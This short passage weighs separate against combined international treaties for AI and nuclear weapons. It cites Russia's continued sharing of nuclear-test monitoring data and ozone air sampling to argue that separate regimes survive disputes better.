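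A breakdown in one area of cooperation does not always spread to others. Russia still sends data from its nuclear-test monitoring stations to Vienna despite the war in Ukraine, and ozone monitoring depends mostly on air samples that scientists can collect outside a suspected country. Separate treaties, each with its own monitoring, could more easily survive the collapse of one of them. A combined treaty would let governments trade a concession on AI for one on nuclear weapons, but a dispute over either could then end the limits on both.
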